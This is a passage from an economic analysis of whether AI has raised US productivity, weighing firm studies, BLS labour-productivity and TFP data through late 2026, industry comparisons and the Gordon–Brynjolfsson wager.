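Some other factor specific to each firm could still explain the result. For example, a company that expects its products to sell well has the money and motive to hire specialists, and its sales per worker will rise even if the specialists achieve nothing. Only a trial that gave AI to randomly chosen firms could fully rule this out, and nobody has run one on this scale.

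Babina and colleagues attribute the gains to "organization capital", a form of intangible capital. It is the lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm, which its people acquire by doing the work. They judge from job descriptions that 58% of AI jobs help build it, compared with 31% of other jobs. The share among AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, while the share among other jobs hardly changed. Babina's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* also reports that the gains were especially strong at firms that started with little organization capital. This counts against the idea that only the best-organised firms benefit, although firms that start behind often catch up for other reasons.

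Canadian data are less favourable. The Dais' *Waiting for takeoff* studied firms that adopted AI between early 2020 and late 2021 and found no significant relationship between adoption and either the level or the growth of TFP one to two years later. That was probably too soon to detect a gain that depends on years of learning, so the result is equally compatible with the American one and with AI having done nothing for these firms.

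The two studies also measure different things. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* warns that conclusions can differ depending on whether the data cover inventing AI, using it, building it in-house or buying it. Counting AI specialists works best for identifying firms that build their own systems, but the typical firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey rents them. So we can't assume that a firm buying chatbot subscriptions will gain 7.5%. We also can't add up firms' gains to get a national figure, because some of the extra sales may have come from competitors.

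### From time saved to national productivity

The Economist offers a simple way to get from experiments to the whole economy:

rise in productivity = rise in the share of work hours that use AI × gain in output during those hours

One estimate of AI's effect on productivity growth multiplies the increase in the share of work hours spent using AI by the average productivity gain from using it. A survey by Bick and colleagues found that the share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. A review by Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found average gains of 15% to 30% in real workplaces. The result is about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth over the year.

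The table extends the calculation to mid-2026, when the share was 6.3%. The last column converts the gain into TFP by multiplying it by labour's share of income, 60%.

| Period | Rise in share of hours | Gain in effective labour | Gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 1.6 points | 0.24–0.48% | 0.14–0.29% |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 0.6 points | 0.09–0.18% | 0.05–0.11% |
| Everything up to mid-2026 | 6.3 points | 0.9–1.9% | 0.6–1.1% |

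Survey noise may explain part of the difference between the first two rows. The last row is more surprising, because it implies that AI has already delivered roughly the 0.66% Acemoglu expected over ten years. Either his estimate was too low, or much of the time people save isn't turning into output.

There are several reasons why the calculation could be too high:

- People may not use the time they save for work. The Economist assumes that they do, and calls its own result almost certainly too generous.
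- Someone may have to check or repair what AI produces, as Chen and Stratton found with code.
- Other parts of the job may not speed up, so that finished work simply waits for the next step.
- Some uses, such as better advertising, mainly take customers from rivals.
- Firms have to pay for AI, and the computing it needs uses up resources.

Other omissions would make it too low:

- An agent that works overnight takes up almost none of anyone's hours, so the survey hardly counts it.
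- The experiments mostly tested older systems, and current ones may save more time per hour of use.
- The survey covers generative AI, so it misses older kinds such as machine vision in factories.
- AI may improve the quality of work or make new products possible without saving any time.
- Firms may gain more once they reorganise, and faster research could raise productivity later.

The reasons for a lower figure probably matter more for 2024 and 2025, when most people used chatbots for help with separate tasks and few managers saw any gain. As firms hand whole tasks to agents, the number of hours in which people use AI will become a worse measure of how much work it does.

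## What the national statistics show up to late 2026

Since 2019, output per hour in the United States has grown about 50% faster than it did between 2007 and 2019. TFP growth has improved less, and it weakened in 2025 and early 2026, just as people were using more AI. The improvement began before many firms used AI, so AI can't have started it. AI may now be adding a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

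### The latest figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, shows that output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked did not change. The Bureau had first estimated 3.6% and raised the figure almost entirely because new data showed more output.

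We can learn little from a single quarter, because growth varies widely between quarters and the estimates can be revised. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put growth in output per hour at 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Bureau cut its estimate for the first quarter of 2026 from 0.8% to 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, but half of that increase came in the last three months. In the previous three quarters, it grew at an annual rate of about 1.6%, almost the same as in 2007–19.

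Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in 2007–19 and 2.2% since 1947. Growth has therefore returned to its post-war average but is well below the 3% a year of the 1990s revival. Manufacturing has contributed very little this time, as its output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019. In the 1990s, makers of computers and chips were an important source of the revival.

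The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates TFP once a year. The table shows its figures for annual TFP growth in private nonfarm business, in per cent.

| Measure | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Capital | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Hours worked | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Labour productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points after 2019, and TFP accounts for 0.4 of those points. Over six years, that made the level of TFP about 2.4% higher than it would otherwise have been, a gain roughly a fifth as large as that of the 1990s revival. But TFP growth almost halved in 2025, which explains most of that year's slowdown in labour productivity growth.

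All these figures depend on how well statisticians count hours. In its March release, the Bureau lowered its estimates of hours from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with new data for the fourth quarter, this raised labour productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that estimates will be biased if the data used to correct them leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If hours grew by 0.3 points a year more than the Bureau estimates, the figures overstate labour productivity growth by 0.3 points and TFP growth by about 0.2 points. Nobody seems to know the size of this error, but it could easily be as large as any effect of AI so far.

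### How data centres enter the figures

Data-centre investment affects labour productivity and TFP differently, and the effects change between the year a company buys servers and the years it uses them.

Suppose a country buys $10 of servers. If they are imported, investment and imports both rise by $10, and because statisticians subtract imports, GDP doesn't change. If domestic firms make them, GDP may rise by up to $10, but making them takes workers and machines, so labour productivity rises only if those workers produce more per hour than average. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to American GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026. In quarters when computer imports jumped, however, they offset much of the investment.

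Once the servers are running, they count as capital. Suppose they cost $4 a year, including a normal return for their owner and their loss of value. With hours unchanged, the effect on productivity depends on how much they add to output:

| Extra output from the servers | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| $0, because they stand idle | no change | −0.4% |
| $4, which just covers their cost | +0.4% | no change |
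| $6 | +0.6% | +0.2% |

The middle row shows how a building boom can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. The top row shows that overbuilding, or building ahead of demand, lowers TFP for a time. GDP is also measured before subtracting the wear on equipment, so part of the $4 in the middle row must be spent on replacing the servers.

These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians may credit some of AI's gains to capital when they belong in TFP, or the reverse. Errors in measuring prices can also distort the figures, because statisticians often infer a service's output from its revenue. If AI makes legal advice cheaper and they miss part of the fall in price, they will record too little output.

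So far, the boom has had little effect on the Bureau's measure of capital. Capital grew by 2.7% in 2025, the same as in 2023 and 2024. In 2024, the latest year with detailed data, computers and other information-processing equipment added 0.3 percentage points to capital growth, less than the year before. Capital earns a little over a third of income, so this equipment added only about 0.1 points to output growth. The effect is small because servers are still a small part of the capital stock, which includes every office, factory and lorry in the country. The Bureau's detailed data for 2025, when investment was much larger, may show a bigger effect.

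### Why TFP looks weaker in some series than in others

Chad Syverson's August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group describes a clear acceleration in labour productivity and says in a footnote that TFP shows the same pattern. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that TFP has grown only modestly since 2022. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, finds TFP little changed, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason*.

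These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different series and dates.

| Series | Period | Adjusted for utilisation? | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2007–19 | No | 0.6 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2019–25 | No | 1.0 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2025 | No | 0.8 |
| San Francisco Fed | Year to Q2 2026 | No | 1.1 |
| San Francisco Fed | Year to Q1 2026 | Yes | 0.07 |
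| San Francisco Fed | Year to Q2 2026 | Yes | −0.4 |

The St. Louis Fed quotes the 0.07% figure. Syverson's claim fits the first two rows, which compare long periods, end before 2026, and make no adjustment for utilisation (how hard firms are using their workers and machines). The San Francisco economists start in 2022 and adjust for utilisation. Without that adjustment, the two agencies' figures for recent growth are close.

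Adjusting for utilisation removes 1.5 percentage points from TFP growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Utilisation therefore explains more of that year's gap between labour productivity growth and TFP growth than capital deepening, which is the San Francisco economists' explanation. Capital deepening does account for part of the gap. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 points to labour productivity growth in 2025, but it had already contributed roughly two thirds of a point a year in 2007–19.

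Tedeschi reaches the same view by a different argument. He thinks output per hour has risen because firms are using their existing capital more, with longer production runs, fuller hotels and busier servers. That is a real gain, but it can't continue for long because existing capital has limited capacity.

Luck is more sceptical still in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He calculates that the slowdown in labour input growth is large enough to account for the whole pickup in measured TFP, leaving none to attribute to technology. Growth accounting already subtracts labour input, so hiring fewer people can't raise TFP unless output holds up for some other reason. Output may be holding up because firms are temporarily getting more out of the staff they have, in which case TFP growth should fall back when they start hiring again. Luck leaves open whether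 the gain will last.

The utilisation adjustment could be too large because it relies on changes in hours per worker, and those hours can change for reasons other than demand, such as a shortage of immigrant workers. It also seems odd to treat busier server racks as a rival explanation to AI, since many are busier because customers are using more AI. But even without the adjustment, TFP grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, and no series shows it speeding up as people used more AI.

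The statistics may understate growth somewhat because of the productivity J-curve. But for the understatement to reach even half a percentage point a year, firms' uncounted spending on training and redesign would have to keep rising quickly, which seems unlikely while most firms use AI only lightly.

### Whether a fast period has begun

The San Francisco economists estimate the chance that the United States has entered a period of high productivity growth. Their model assumes that growth switches between fast and slow periods, each with its own average, and that individual quarters vary a good deal around that average.

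As a simplified example, suppose growth averages 3% in fast periods and 1.5% in slow ones, and a typical year differs from the average by one percentage point. A year of 2.5% growth is then about 1.5 times as likely in a fast period as in a slow one. Someone who initially put the chance of a fast period at one in three would raise it to 42% after one such year and 61% after three. Several good years can therefore be too few to tell which kind of period it is.

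With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance of a fast period if it uses labour productivity and 21% if it uses utilisation-adjusted TFP. The two figures can differ without either being wrong, because an economy that is building up capital quickly could have fast growth in output per hour and slow growth in TFP for years. The 21% figure is the relevant one for whether AI can reverse the TFP slowdown. It is unlikely to have risen much since, because adjusted TFP hardly grew over the year to the first quarter of 2026 and fell over the year to the second.

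The economists also reran their model using only data up to 1997, when the 1990s revival was under way but few people had recognised it. The probability of a fast period was rising on both measures in 1996 and 1997 and was higher for labour productivity, but it was not conclusive on either. Labour productivity had begun to pull ahead of TFP around the middle of 1996, much as it has recently. The rerun makes the picture in 1997 look clearer than it was, because it uses revised figures that were not available at the time.

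This shows that weak TFP data don't rule out a boom that has already begun, but it doesn't show that a boom is likely. The economists chose the 1990s because they knew a boom followed, and we can't tell from one episode how often labour productivity grows faster than TFP without a boom following. They call the result a reason for "cautious optimism" and say the pickup could still prove temporary.

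### Whether AI is the cause

Timing is the best evidence that AI did not start the pickup. Syverson dates the pickup to the middle of 2022, after the pandemic's distortions had faded, and puts growth since then at about 2.2% a year. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November, AI investment was still small relative to the economy, and hardly anyone was using generative AI at work. Syverson suggests another possible cause that fits the timing better. People changed jobs and started businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also conclude that the pickup mostly reflects factors that predate generative AI.

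AI could still have replaced those earlier causes as they faded. Syverson allows for this, and thinks it becomes more plausible the longer fast growth lasts. But the previous section's estimate from hours of AI use was less than 0.2% for the year to mid-2026, while labour productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.8 points a year higher than in the previous cycle. On those figures, AI would explain only a modest part of the pickup.

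Comparing industries is a more direct test. If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have sped up more in industries that use it heavily than in the rest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' industry figures, published on 20 November 2026, look encouraging at first. The table combines the Bureau's *Table 4. Sources of labor productivity, 2025* (2026) with the previous year's figures, as first published in its *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025). The first three industries have the highest AI adoption, according to Syverson, and the next three the lowest.

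| Industry | Labour productivity, 2025 (%) | TFP, 2025 (%) | TFP, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 7.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Finance and insurance | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| Professional and technical services | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mining | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Construction | −2.8 | −1.0 | 1.2 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| Retail trade | 0.5 | −2.3 | 6.0 |

In 2025, TFP rose in all three of the industries that use AI most and fell in all three that use it least. Chance alone would put the three heavy users ahead of the three light users about one time in 20. But there was no such pattern in 2024, when the light users did slightly better on average. Retail TFP went from a rise of 6.0% to a fall of 2.3%, which surely does not reflect a loss of retail know-how. Single years are too erratic to settle the matter, though a second year with the same pattern as 2025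 would be hard to dismiss.

Studies covering longer periods link AI use to productivity growth, but not clearly to the acceleration. In the Kansas City Fed bulletin *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) compared industries between late 2023 and mid-2025. Labour productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. Differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries.

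This comparison has a serious weakness, because the industries that adopted AI early were already growing faster. Tedeschi finds that their lead predates the pandemic. Soto and colleagues sort industries into three groups by exposure to AI and find that productivity trends in each have been fairly steady. The question is whether the heavy users have pulled further ahead.

Çakır Melek and Miller's second comparison comes closer to this. They measured how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had changed since the 2010s, and AI use accounted for only 3% of the variation. Manufacturing's contribution had risen more than the information industry's, although factories use less AI. The gains were also concentrated. When industries were ranked from the lowest contribution to the highest and added up, the total stayed below zero until 64% of the economy had been included.

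Syverson ran a similar test, comparing 2019–25 with 2007–19. Contributions rose more in industries that used more AI, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. This is mainly because of retail, where productivity sped up a great deal although few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong. Syverson admits that he is on "thin statistical ice" in leaving out an industry because it doesn't fit, and I would give the version without retail little weight, because the comparison is supposed to detect large accelerations that had nothing to do with AI.

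Both tests could also hide an effect of AI because an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth. A small industry transformed by AI may count for less than a large one that improved slightly for other reasons. Syverson's recent period also includes several years before generative AI was in use.

The information industry, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, is the most likely place to find a real effect from AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that the industry's output per worker rose 13.7% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7% a year since 2010. The industry employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so the industry accounts for roughly 7% of output. Growth six points above the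 industry's average would add about 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker, which was 2.2% that year and has averaged 1.2% since 2010.

This could be a large part of the recent improvement, but much of it may not be TFP. In the Bureau's figures for 2025, TFP accounts for only 1.9 points of the industry's 7.6% growth in output per hour, while more capital per hour accounts for 2.7 points and buying more services from other firms for 2.4. When a company fills a data centre with servers that need few staff, its output per worker rises sharply even if its methods haven't improved.

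### The case that the gains have begun

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that the productivity take-off was already visible. According to Fortune (2026), he believes productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 and that the economy is moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the phase in which the investment pays off. Revised jobs data had shown lower employment than first estimated, and the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics made a related argument about information and communications firms, whose output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while their employment fell. He thought the job cuts had gone on too long to be just a correction of overhiring during the pandemic.

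Alex Imas changed his mind at about the same time. He had written that the gains found in experiments were not yet visible in national data, but in a March update he said that a large upward revision now showed signs of them.

Later data support this argument less well. In March the Bureau put labour productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2%, well above the 1.5% of 2007–19 but not double it, and below the 3.0% of 2024. TFP growth slowed too. If the economy had reached the later part of the J-curve, measured TFP should have grown unusually fast, and it did not. The jobs revision is also uncertain evidence, since it depends on counting hours correctly in a year when immigration was changing quickly. The very strong third quarter of 2026 supports Brynjolfsson's case, but we don't yet know how much of the growth was TFP.

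Tedeschi doubts that AI is the main cause, but he told Axios it looks increasingly likely that a period of fast productivity growth has begun, with AI contributing to it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI contributes.

Other countries provide a rough check. Workers in Europe can use the same chatbots as American workers, yet output per hour in the euro area barely grew between late 2019 and mid-2024, and Britain and Canada did little better. Few people anywhere used AI for much of their work in those years, so the American lead probably had other causes. Energy prices also rose much more in Europe in 2022, so the comparison is imperfect. If AI is now raising productivity by itself, productivity growth should start to pick up in other countries where many people use it, even if they build few data centres.

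### The wager between Gordon and Brynjolfsson

Robert Gordon and Brynjolfsson registered their bet on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity in American private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, but Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

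Brynjolfsson is well ahead in his bet that productivity growth will average over 1.8% a year for ten years. An average of 1.8% would raise output per hour by 19.5% over the decade. On the nearest official measure, it grew by 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, a total of 16.6%. Growth of just under 0.8% a year from now on would be enough for him to win. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave him a 66% chance in *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, which looks low to me given this lead, even allowing for revisions. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* notes that Brynjolfsson has not claimed victory.

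The bet is about output per hour, so Brynjolfsson could win through investment alone, even if TFP grew no faster than before. The decade also began with a pandemic that changed how people worked. Gordon himself expected the pandemic to raise productivity slightly by pushing firms to digitise, according to *The coming productivity growth* (2021). Most importantly, much of Brynjolfsson's lead dates from before AI was in wide use. If productivity growth now fell back to 1.5%, its average in the slow years before the pandemic, the decade would still average about 2.0% and he would win the $400.
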